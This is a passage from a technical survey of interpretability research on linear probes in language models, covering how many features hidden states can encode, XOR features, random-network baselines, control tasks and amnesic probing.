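| Qwen 3 4B | 2,560 | MLP neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2,560 | transcoder units | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 |

The mean AUC of 0.988 that Shabalin and Piotrowski quote for neurons is in the range for probes that combine eight neurons. Single neurons in Gemma 3 4B averaged only 0.85 to 0.89 in any one layer. Almost no neuron passed the check on strongest activations, which tested neurons individually. This shows that individual neurons are not dedicated to these phrases, but it isn't evidence against the eight-neuron probes.

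The transcoder results are more informative about hidden states. A unit in the Gemma transcoder takes a weighted sum of the MLP layer's input, which is the hidden state after attention and rescaling, and is active only if the sum passes a threshold. The unit is therefore a linear probe on the rescaled hidden state, with weights learned without labels. In the first layer, the AUC of the best unit for each bigram averaged 0.988 across bigrams. A probe fitted to the labels could use the same weights, so it would probably do about as well or better with enough training examples.

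This is good evidence that hundreds of bigrams are readable from one layer, but weak evidence that the model computes them. In the earlier example of an additive code in 768 dimensions, a probe that only added two token scores had an AUC of 0.994 on hard negatives. Gemma's first attention layer could supply such a code before the first MLP layer runs. An AUC of 0.988 also allows many false positives. If a phrase has 50 hard negatives for each true occurrence, an average of 0.6 of them would score higher than the true occurrence.

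Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether the passage that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the right bigram. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 1,134 bigrams (75.6%), with the units spread over six layers. In Qwen 3 4B, it did for 21.7%. Another Qwen transcoder, trained with a different objective, had a similar AUC but passed the check for only 2.6% of the bigrams. AUC on hard negatives is therefore a poor guide to whether a unit responds mainly to its bigram. The check uses only one passage per unit, so it doesn't measure precision either.

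This test used fewer bigrams than each model has dimensions, including the third model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 2,816. But the same list would outnumber the dimensions of a smaller model, such as GPT-2 Small with 768 or Gemma 3 1B with 1,152. A direct test would also have to follow the counting protocol, which requires probes on the full hidden state of one layer, bigrams that share no tokens, and running text. About 33 million tokens of text would contain around 100 occurrences of even the rarest candidate bigram. Reading the full hidden state might raise the scores, since *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that word identity and inflection were easier to read from it than from the outputs of attention layers at nearly all depths.

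The existing examples would be enough to start training probes in 768 dimensions, but too few for Gemma 3 4B. A probe on that model has 2,561 parameters and could separate 3,200 examples even if the labels were random.

### 1,500 sign patterns

In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla claims to find 1,500 features in each of four language models using only the sign of each hidden-state coordinate. That is fewer than each model's hidden dimension: 2,560 for Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3 4B, 4,096 for Mistral 7B, and 5,120 for Qwen3-32B.

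Nalagatla's experiment produced 1,500 features because it built one for each of 1,500 randomly chosen tokens. Nalagatla first passed every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and recorded the sign of each coordinate in one layer. For each chosen token, the method then found the 20 tokens with the most similar signs and built a feature from the coordinates on which all 20 had the same sign. Almost every feature responded to less than 0.1% of the vocabulary, which was the main criterion for success.

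That criterion is easy to meet. A typical feature in Qwen 3.5-4B specifies the signs of about 900 coordinates, and few tokens outside the original cluster will match most of them. Two starting tokens from the same cluster could also give nearly the same feature. Nalagatla inspected a sample and found that the tokens in a feature usually had related meanings or sounds, but recall and precision can't be measured without labels.

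A separate test used 175 labelled categories, such as animals, emotions and professions, each defined by 50 example tokens. The sign method scored a token by the share of the category's coordinates that had the expected sign. Its mean AUC against the rest of the vocabulary was 0.975 to 0.993, depending on the model. Logistic regression, a true linear probe, reached 0.9997 in a comparison where the sign method scored 0.981.

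These scores are for isolated tokens. On 25,600 tokens of running text, the sign method's mean AUC fell to 0.86 for Mistral, 0.81 for Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.72 for Gemma. The method picked up some context. Tested on 77 words with two senses, such as "train", it gave a higher category score when the word had the matching sense for 77–79% of the words in three models and 60% in Qwen3-32B.

Nalagatla also argues that D coordinates provide 3ᴰ − 1 possible features, because each coordinate can be positive, negative or unused, and at least one must be used. This counts every pattern someone could define, but most of these patterns overlap too heavily to occur independently. Similarly, ten token probes can be combined into 1,023 detectors for groups of tokens. One test had more features than dimensions, but it used a small artificial network, where the method recovered 23 of 24 features from 20 dimensions.

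### Probes for a whole vocabulary

Feucht and colleagues came closest to testing more than d linear probes on ordinary text. They trained a separate probe for each layer and nearby token position, with one output for each token in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7b, each probe amounts to 32,000 linear probes on the same 4,096-dimensional hidden state, or about eight per dimension. In Llama-3-8b, which has the same hidden dimension, each amounts to 128,000, or about 31 per dimension.

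Feucht and colleagues tested their Llama-2-7b probes on 273,000 unseen tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, so tokens appeared at roughly their natural frequencies. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of positions where the probe scored the correct token highest. The probe makes one guess per position and each position has one correct token, so every wrong guess is both a false positive for one token and a miss for another. Top-1 accuracy therefore equals both pooled precision and pooled recall. The test covered more than d features, and accuracy was high in the early layers for the current and previous tokens.

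However, pooled scores can hide failures on rare tokens. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common token is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a vocabulary of 32,000, the 4,096 most common tokens would make up 81% of the text. A probe could therefore reach 81% accuracy without recognizing any of the other 28,000 or so.

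To show that more than 4,096 tokens are readable, a researcher would need the recall and precision for each token. The test set is too small for this. Under Zipf's law, the 4,096th most common token would occur only about six times in it, and only about 250 tokens would occur at least 100 times. Getting 100 occurrences of the 4,096th token would require 4.5 million tokens of text.

The training set is similarly limited. It contains 428,000 tokens, so the 4,096th most common token would appear about ten times, and a probe that fails on a rare token may have had too few examples. Training on more text would take a lot of compute for all the layers and positions in this study, since each probe took six to eight hours to train on one graphics processor, but counting detectable features requires only one layer.

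If the probes for the previous and current tokens are each right at 95% of positions, both are right at at least 90% of positions. Together they identify the bigram at those positions, out of about a billion possible pairs in Llama-2-7b. An additive code is enough for this. This accuracy doesn't show that a separate linear probe would work for each bigram, because top-1 accuracy doesn't test whether one threshold works at every position.

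### Erasure in names and split words

The layer matters most for the phrases a researcher is likely to choose. Feucht and colleagues found the sharp drop in accuracy at the ends of names in 5,063 factual prompts, and again at the ends of about 81,000 words that Llama-2-7b splits into several tokens. Accuracy didn't drop as much at the first and middle tokens of names, which suggests that the cause wasn't a shortage of names in the probes' training data. Names were also about as well represented in that data as other sequences of tokens.

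A probe for "Star Wars" can therefore use the separate signals for "Star" and "Wars" in the earliest layers, but these signals soon fade. A probe that still works several layers later is better evidence of a signal for the phrase itself. It isn't conclusive, because Feucht and colleagues measured erasure with probes that had to work for tokens in general. Information about the separate words might still be there in a different direction at the ends of names, where a probe trained only on "Star Wars" could find it.

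Feucht and colleagues then used erasure to look for token sequences that act as single units. They scored a sequence higher if the probes' probabilities for its tokens dropped between layers 1 and 9, and lower if the probabilities for tokens just outside it also dropped. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method found 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b, including "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic", and 892 for Llama-3-8b.

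About 45% of the sequences listed for Llama-2-7b were names or words split into several tokens, but the list included less than 2% of all such words in the articles. These figures are the precision and recall of the list, not of the token probes. Even if every sequence on the list had a working probe, there would still be fewer probes than dimensions.

### Token vectors at the output

The output layer also has more token vectors than dimensions. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between these vectors in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They rescaled each vector to length 1 and averaged the squared overlap over pairs of tokens. The average fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of hidden-state dimensions.

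Interference between real token vectors decreases with width at the rate predicted for random directions, whose average squared overlap is 1/d. But that rate doesn't determine how large the overlaps are, since 3/d would shrink just as fast. Guha found heavy overlaps in most models with a shared input and output table.

Liu and colleagues suggest that language models may easily keep overlaps small because their vocabularies are not too large. Overlaps are smallest when every pair of vectors meets at the same angle, which is possible for at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors in d dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, this limit is 295,296, far more than its 50,257 tokens. Such an arrangement may not exist for a particular number of vectors within the limit, but near-optimal arrangements are enough for most purposes.

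Liu and colleagues connected overlap with performance by training small networks to reconstruct artificial features from fewer dimensions. When a network represented all of its features in overlapping directions, its error usually fell in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In the language models, the part of the prediction error that depended on model size fell at a similar rate, 1/d⁰·⁹¹. The researchers concluded that overlap helps explain why larger models perform better.

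The match is suggestive, but wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit doesn't separate the effect of less overlap from that of more layers. The fit also doesn't show how many tokens the output layer can score correctly. The 2022 search by Grivas and colleagues, which found no unreachable tokens in language models, is more informative on that point.

### Learned units as detectors

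Sparse autoencoders and transcoders have the largest numbers of detectors. One transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 units for a hidden state of 2,560 dimensions, or about 100 per dimension. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that about 175,000 of these units were active at least once in a sample of web text, and that an average of 47 were active at each token.

For a feature with labels, the units learned by sparse autoencoders don't seem to be better detectors than ordinary probes. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did not outperform logistic regression on their 113 tasks. This makes sense because logistic regression can fit any weights, including those of a learned unit. Learned units could still help when labels are scarce, because a researcher can use the labels to choose a unit instead of fitting hundreds or thousands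 of weights.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same 113 tasks on eight models with 1,152 to 4,096 dimensions. In every model, the best single neuron had a higher mean AUC than the best single transcoder unit. In Gemma 3 4B, the scores were 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for transcoder units, rising to 0.919 and 0.907 with 16 of each. Transcoders therefore have an advantage on specific phrases but not on broader properties such as topic or sentiment. With only 113 tasks, neither study tested whether more than d features are readable.

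The number of units in a transcoder or autoencoder is a poor estimate of the number of features. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can split one feature across several units. They also cite evidence that autoencoders with nearly random directions score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common measures.

Training the network twice and keeping only the units that appear both times gives a stricter count. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a unit as recurring if both its input and output weights had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a unit in the other run. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such matches don't happen by chance.

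| Units in the transcoder | Recurring units | Recurring units that closely match an MLP neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

When the number of units increased about thirtyfold, the number that recurred only slightly more than doubled. Still, 22,000 is more than eight times the hidden dimension.

Nearly half of these 22,000 units closely match neurons that the model already had. The MLP layer has 10,240 neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count each one twice because its activation can be positive or negative, so the layer has 20,480 detectors before any transcoder is trained. Any MLP layer with more neurons than the hidden state has dimensions contains more than d detectors, whatever they detect. With another training method, 67,000 of 262,000 units recurred, and at most 13,000 of those matched neurons. Shabalin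 and Piotrowski do not explain what the other recurring units represent.

Recurring units are good candidates to count as readable features because they are stable and their weights are already available. Each one still needs a definition that a program or a person can apply to new text, and a measurement of how often the unit is active when the definition applies and when it doesn't. The units would also have to pass the rank test for labels.

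### Number of features and hidden dimension

The table lists the number of features, tokens or units in each experiment (m) next to the hidden dimension of the model (d).

| Experiment | What it examined | m | d | Is m above d? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, repeated by Shabalin and Piotrowski | MLP neurons and transcoder units | 113 | 1,152–4,096 | No | mean AUC of 0.84–0.88 for the best neuron |
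| *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* | MLP neurons | 157 | 512–4,096 | No | near-perfect separation of compound words from hard negatives |
| Nalagatla, labelled categories | signs of hidden-state coordinates | 175 | 2,560–5,120 | No | mean AUC of 0.98–0.99 on isolated tokens, 0.72–0.86 in running text for three models |
| Nalagatla, unlabelled patterns | signs of hidden-state coordinates | 1,500 | 2,560–5,120 | No | no labels to test against |
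| Shabalin and Piotrowski, bigrams in Gemma 3 4B | single transcoder units, layers 0–5 | 1,500 | 2,560 | No | mean AUC of 0.96–0.99 against hard negatives |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, recurring units | transcoder units, layer 22 | 22,000 | 2,560 | Yes | stable between two training runs, no labels |
| Feucht and colleagues | hidden states, one layer at a time | 32,000 and 128,000 | 4,096 | Yes | high pooled accuracy in early layers, no scores for each token |
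| Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | output token vectors | 50,257 | 768 | Yes | overlaps between weights, no probe scores |

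## Can a probe succeed on a feature that training never put there?

A probe can work on a feature that the model has no apparent reason to compute, and some probes work on untrained networks. The signal may come from the token embeddings, from random mixing inside the layers, or from computations that serve another purpose. A particularly puzzling case is the *XOR* of two features, which is present when exactly one of them is.

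### AND, OR and XOR on a square

Suppose features a and b each have their own direction and the hidden state contains nothing else. The four combinations then lie at the corners of a square, and a probe can add the two features' strengths.

| a | b | a + b | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes | no |

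As with bigrams, a threshold of 1.5 on the sum detects AND, and a threshold of 0.5 detects OR, so a probe can detect both once a and b are readable. A probe for XOR would have to score high in the two middle rows and low in the other two. No choice of weights can do this, because the scores in the middle rows add up to the same total as the scores in the other two. This is also why no probe on an additive code could pick out the basketball players. If the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe for XOR can reach at most 75% accuracy, for example by detecting OR.

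A linear probe can detect AND and OR of two features without training having put them there only if the features are clearly on or off. If a and b are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and count as present above 0.5, the AND region is one quarter of the square of possible values, and no straight line can separate it from the rest.

A linear probe can read the XOR of two features when the hidden states for their four combinations don't all lie in one plane, because a flat boundary can then divide them in any way. Suppose the hidden state has a third direction with strength 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The score a + b − 2·AND is then 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four combinations, which is XOR. The probe can also pick up a much fainter interaction, such as a strength of 0.01, by using a weight of −200 instead of −2, as long as the noise in that direction is much smaller than 0.01.

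### Marks's experiments

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that models may make the XOR of two readable features readable too, even when they have no obvious use for it. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks set out to refute this suggestion, but his experiments supported it.

Marks used 1,500 statements like "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and the negation of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He ran them through Llama-2-13B and trained probes on the 5,120-dimensional hidden state at the final period after layer 14. The basic features were whether the text began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks trained the probes on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest.

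The XOR probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case Marks tried. "Contains *not*" XOR "is true" indicates whether the city really is in the country named, but "begins with *Alice*" XOR "contains *not*" has no obvious use. He got similar results when he put the name at the end, and when he added "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" to random text.

He also subtracted the average hidden state of the negated statements from each of their hidden states, and did the same for the statements without "not". If the two features were encoded purely additively, this would put "Alice" statements with and without "not" in the same place, and XOR accuracy would fall to 50%. The XOR probes still worked well, so the two features must interact.

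### Two troubling implications

If models made every XOR readable, XORs of XORs would have to be readable too. Three features have seven such XORs, counting the features themselves, and 20 features have more than a million. GPT-2 Small can't make all of these readable. A reply to Marks showed, using a theorem by Forster, that perfect probes for all the XORs of n features each need at least 2^(n/2) adjustable numbers if the features can occur in every combination. For 20 features that is 1,024, but a probe on GPT-2 Small has only 769.

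XORs of feature pairs alone can inflate a count of detected features. 40 features form 780 pairs, more than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. If the features are independent, the labels for these XORs also pass the rank test. A researcher could therefore report more than 768 working probes from only 40 properties of the text.

Marks's other worry was that XORs should stop probes from generalizing. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on text where b is always absent. In this text, a and "a XOR b" are the same, so the probe puts weight on both directions. When b is present, "a XOR b" is the opposite of a. If the two directions are equally strong, their contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. In practice, probes often generalize. Marks's truth probe worked on "Bob" statements after training only on "Alice" statements, though it worked less well on statements with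 "not" after training on statements without it.

This problem mostly disappears if XOR directions are weak. Suppose the probe's weights follow the difference between the average positive and the average negative hidden state. If the XOR direction is a third as strong as the direction for a, it adds 1/9 of a's contribution to the score gap in training and subtracts the same amount in the new text, so the gap shrinks by only 20%. Marks's data fit this explanation. When he ranked directions by how much the hidden states varied along them, "not" appeared in the first, "Alice" in the third, and their XOR only from the sixth onward.

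### Are the probes overfitting?

With 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions, a probe can fit any labels, but memorization would hurt it on these test examples. A statement and its negation begin with the same name, so they have opposite labels for "Alice" XOR "not". A probe that memorized a label for each city would get the negation wrong.

Commenters noticed that some probes on a scrambled network scored below 50%, and then found a flaw in the data split. Suppose ten statements mention India and five are true. If all five true ones are in the training set, any India statements in the test set must be false. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will then do worse than chance. This flaw tends to lower scores, so it can't explain the near-perfect ones.

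A more serious concern is that nearly all the sentences follow the same template, which leaves little noise to obscure a faint interaction. One commenter tried the "Alice" and "Bob" prefixes on 100,000 Amazon reviews with a different model. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment were each over 90% accurate, but a probe for their XOR reached only 75%, no better than a probe for OR could do. The commenter described this result as preliminary.

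### Does random mixing explain it?

Any layer with a nonlinear function mixes its inputs, so XORs might become readable by accident. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes ANDs readable, and XOR follows from AND by the formula above.

Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within each of Llama-2-13B's parameter arrays. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the scrambled network, but a probe for their XOR reached at most 75% accuracy. Random mixing was therefore not enough to make the XOR linearly readable in this network.

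Fabien Roger's simulation suggests when random layers might be enough to make XORs readable. He passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random MLP layers, adding each layer's output to its input as a transformer does. A linear probe could read the XOR of two features when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when each feature occupied one coordinate. A likely reason is that copying leaves fewer features for the same number of dimensions. An input with 768 coordinates holds 768 features without copying, which form 294,528 pairs, each with its own XOR. With 32 copies of each feature, it holds only 24 features, which form 276 pairs.

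### Weak signals and by-products of training

A probe can detect an interaction accurately even when the interaction is too faint to notice in any one direction. Suppose the average values for "XOR present" and "XOR absent" differ by only 0.2 standard deviations of the noise in each of 1,000 directions. A probe using one direction would be right 54% of the time. If the noise is independent, adding the values along all 1,000 directions multiplies the difference by 1,000 and the noise by only about 32. A threshold halfway between the two averages is then 3.2 standard deviations from each, and the probe is right 99.9% of the time.

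One commenter suggested that attention could produce such differences. A head that copies information from both "Alice" and "not" has to divide its attention between them, so it copies less from "Alice" when "not" is present. With many heads affected in different ways, the four combinations would no longer form a flat parallelogram. Marks leaned toward a related explanation, that the model computes many useful features, some of which happen to correlate with the AND of a and b. But he found it surprising that accidental correlations would give nearly perfect probes.

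Computation in superposition offers a concrete way for this to happen. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs. It had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, with three inputs active at a time. Each neuron learned roughly one of two weights for each input, such as 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups:

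- A has a weight of 0.1 for both inputs.
- B1 has 0.1 for a and −0.25 for b.
- B2 has −0.25 for a and 0.1 for b.
- C has −0.25 for both.

The table shows their outputs with a constant of 0.05 added to each neuron's input and all other inputs ignored.

| a | b | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 6.67(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
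| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first formula gives AND, which the network learned to compute. The second gives XOR, which it wasn't trained to compute. Newgas points out that other weights on the same neurons can produce any other function of the two inputs. This only worked when few inputs were active. With 10 or more of the 100 active, training tended to produce solutions that added the two inputs or left the first layer's weights at their initial values.

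The idea that the XOR is a by-product of trained computation fits Marks's results better than random mixing does, because probes could read the XOR in the trained model but not in the scrambled one. It also explains why the XOR's direction was weak. However, nobody has traced an XOR in Llama-2-13B to the neurons or attention heads that produce it.

Training may also have produced a feature that has no apparent use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify two ways training can produce features that don't help predict the next token. Later positions may use the feature, retrieving it through attention. Or computing the feature may be useful at other positions, and the model computes it here too because it applies the same weights at every position.

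In one test, Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences whose first half was random. In the second half, the correct tokens were those that had most often followed "A" in the first half. The feature "the previous token is A" was useless for predicting the next token in the random half, but probes could read it there. When the researchers blocked both of these routes during training, the probes did substantially worse. A bigram feature could likewise be useless at "security" and still be there because the model uses it at a later token.

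### Probes on untrained networks

Researchers can find out how much of a result doesn't depend on training by repeating the experiment on a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did this 100 times for each of three tasks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which, under a standard analysis, a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people.

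In BERT, an early transformer, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on randomized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomized copies only in the middle layers. In a third test, probes on Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and probes still explained 38% after the embeddings had passed through randomized layers. Probes on the trained layers did better than this, and the difference was clear by the final layers.

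According to the paper, much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. The comparison measures what the trained layers add, so these results don't mean that BERT's other layers lack this information.

Probing randomized models also works better for some features than for others. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in three language models and in randomized versions of them. The mean score was 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in the randomized ones, where 0.5 is chance. In the randomized models, 11 features reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in Mistral 7B, and none did in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3 4B.

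The baseline has to fit the same parameters to the probing task in the random network as in the trained one. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) retrained the token embeddings along with the probe, and those embeddings could have supplied much of the signal. It therefore retrained them in the random network too, so the networks differed only in whether their layers' weights came from training or were random.

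### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Learned units can mislead in the same way. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of them. Each autoencoder had 64 units per hidden-state dimension, with 32 active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 units from each autoencoder and had a language model explain what each unit responds to. They then tested whether the language model could use the explanation to tell where the unit was active.

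The scores for trained and random transformers were often similar, especially in the larger models. They fell to near chance only when a token received a new random embedding each time it appeared. This suggests that consistent token embeddings are enough to produce units that are easy to explain.

The units themselves differed, however. A typical unit in random transformers responded to one token or a few, while units in the later layers of trained transformers responded to a wider variety. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that average explanation scores can't show whether autoencoders find more in trained models. Even a count of hundreds of thousands of explainable units could consist mostly of units that each respond to one token or a few.

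### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also learn a task by itself, using only the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with *control tasks*, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew each label from 45 tags. A probe can learn a control task only by memorizing each word's label. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

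They tested two layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that isn't a transformer, and an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings.

| Hidden states | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
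| Untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The small neural network was barely better than the linear probe on real tags but much better at memorizing random ones. This supports using linear probes, although a linear probe also got 71% of the random tags right. Selectivity also changes the comparison between networks. Judged by accuracy alone, layer 2 of ELMo seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech beyond what the untrained network provides, but the probe's higher selectivity on that layer suggests that it relies less on word identity there.

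Later papers disputed how to interpret these results. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its probe scored 74% on a control task, although another test in the paper had suggested that the probe learned little by itself. Hidden states contain the word's identity, which is much of what the task requires.

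*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. This penalizes a probe that is accurate but hard to learn. The paper argues that this measure avoids the careful tuning that selectivity requires.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode a property. But high selectivity doesn't show that training put the property there, since the untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the controls to its own data. Its probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help when inserted into another run. States from earlier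 positions helped more often, so a probe could do well by reading only position. To rule this out, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis did better on the real labels, with mean differences in AUC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### What to subtract from a count of bigrams

If a researcher claims only that more than d bigrams are readable, these baselines should subtract only the probes that passed by chance. A probe still counts if it also works on a random network. The baselines matter when the researcher claims that training produced the signals.

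The standard control task does not suit a single bigram. It separates a property like "noun" from word identity, but a bigram is just the identity of two words. Detecting "social security" is as arbitrary as detecting any other pair, so selectivity would be near zero even if the model had a dedicated neuron for the phrase.

A more informative test would be to train one probe to detect a randomly chosen half of the 784 pairs formed by 28 tokens. On an additive code, this probe has only 55 effective parameters, far too few to separate 784 randomly labelled pairs. It could therefore succeed on new text only if the hidden states also carried signals specific to individual pairs.

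Random networks can show where those signals come from, but the researcher has to decide which weights to randomize:

| Baseline | What a bigram probe can still use | What to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among positions | chance patterns in the training data | lucky passes, which should be few on new text |
| All layers random, embeddings kept | the current token and a rough mixture of earlier ones | pairs like "Hong Kong", where one word nearly gives away the other |
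| Only the first MLP layer random, attention kept | both tokens, plus accidental mixing | bigrams that need no trained MLP computation |
| Autoencoder on a random transformer | consistent token embeddings | learned units that respond to single tokens |

If all layers are random, attention should spread over many earlier tokens instead of focusing on the previous one. A probe could then detect that "social" occurred somewhere before "security", but not reliably that it came immediately before. Keeping the trained attention layer restores that information and so gives a stricter baseline. Under that baseline, most or all of the bigrams could drop out of the count, because an additive code is already enough to detect them.

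Testing each bigram separately against random networks would take a lot of computation. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%. To keep the chance of any false positive among 1,000 bigrams below 5%, a researcher would need a p-value of 0.005% for each, which takes about 20,000 networks. A researcher can use far less computation by counting the bigrams that pass in each of 100 random networks and comparing those counts with the trained model's.

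## How can one tell which detectable features the model uses?

Control tasks and random networks can help show whether training put a feature into the hidden states, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. Interventions can also mislead, because the best direction for reading a feature is often a poor one for altering it, and when there are more than d directions, any edit along one also affects at least one other.

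### Probing for tense in a network that doesn't need it

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. The networks used designs older than the transformer, and the probes were small neural networks.

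Probes for tense worked about as well on networks trained only on the past tense as on networks trained on mixed tenses. For one design, accuracy was 82.8% after training on the past tense only and 82.9% with the same amount of mixed text. In similar tests for singular and plural subjects and objects, the differences were also less than three percentage points.

Much of this signal came from pretrained word embeddings. When the same design started from random embeddings and trained on the full dataset, accuracy on tense dropped from 82% to 61%, where chance is 50%. Tense also never varied in the past-tense data, so training on that data created no pressure to discard it.

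A test on artificial strings avoids both problems. The task was to say whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings, so its presence varied but had nothing to do with the answer. Probes could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

### Removing properties from BERT

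Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing properties from BERT's last hidden state:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech.
2. Delete the directions it uses from every hidden state.
3. Repeat until a new classifier does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered hidden states to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.

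As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. That figure is so high because the input included the word BERT had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted, out of 768 | Word accuracy afterward | Word accuracy after random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
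| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Basic part of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but deleting this information did not hurt the model's predictions. Deleting part-of-speech information hurt them far more than deleting random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is not very informative, because deleting almost any 738 of the 768 directions would ruin the predictions.

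Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion, but with only six properties, they could have detected only a very strong one. Their finding about phrase boundaries doesn't rule out that BERT uses them in earlier layers, before the point of deletion. And when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, deleting phrase starts lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions, and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.4.

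The number of deleted directions is surprising because reading the same kind of property takes very few. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, projected BERT's hidden states into fewer dimensions and trained small neural networks on the result. Ten dimensions or fewer were enough to identify parts of speech within five points of the best accuracy, whereas making detailed parts of speech unreadable required deleting 585 directions. Either BERT spreads the information very widely, or the procedure deletes much else besides parts of speech.

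### What else the deletion removes

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely partly on a correlated feature even under ideal conditions, where the right feature alone would give perfect accuracy.

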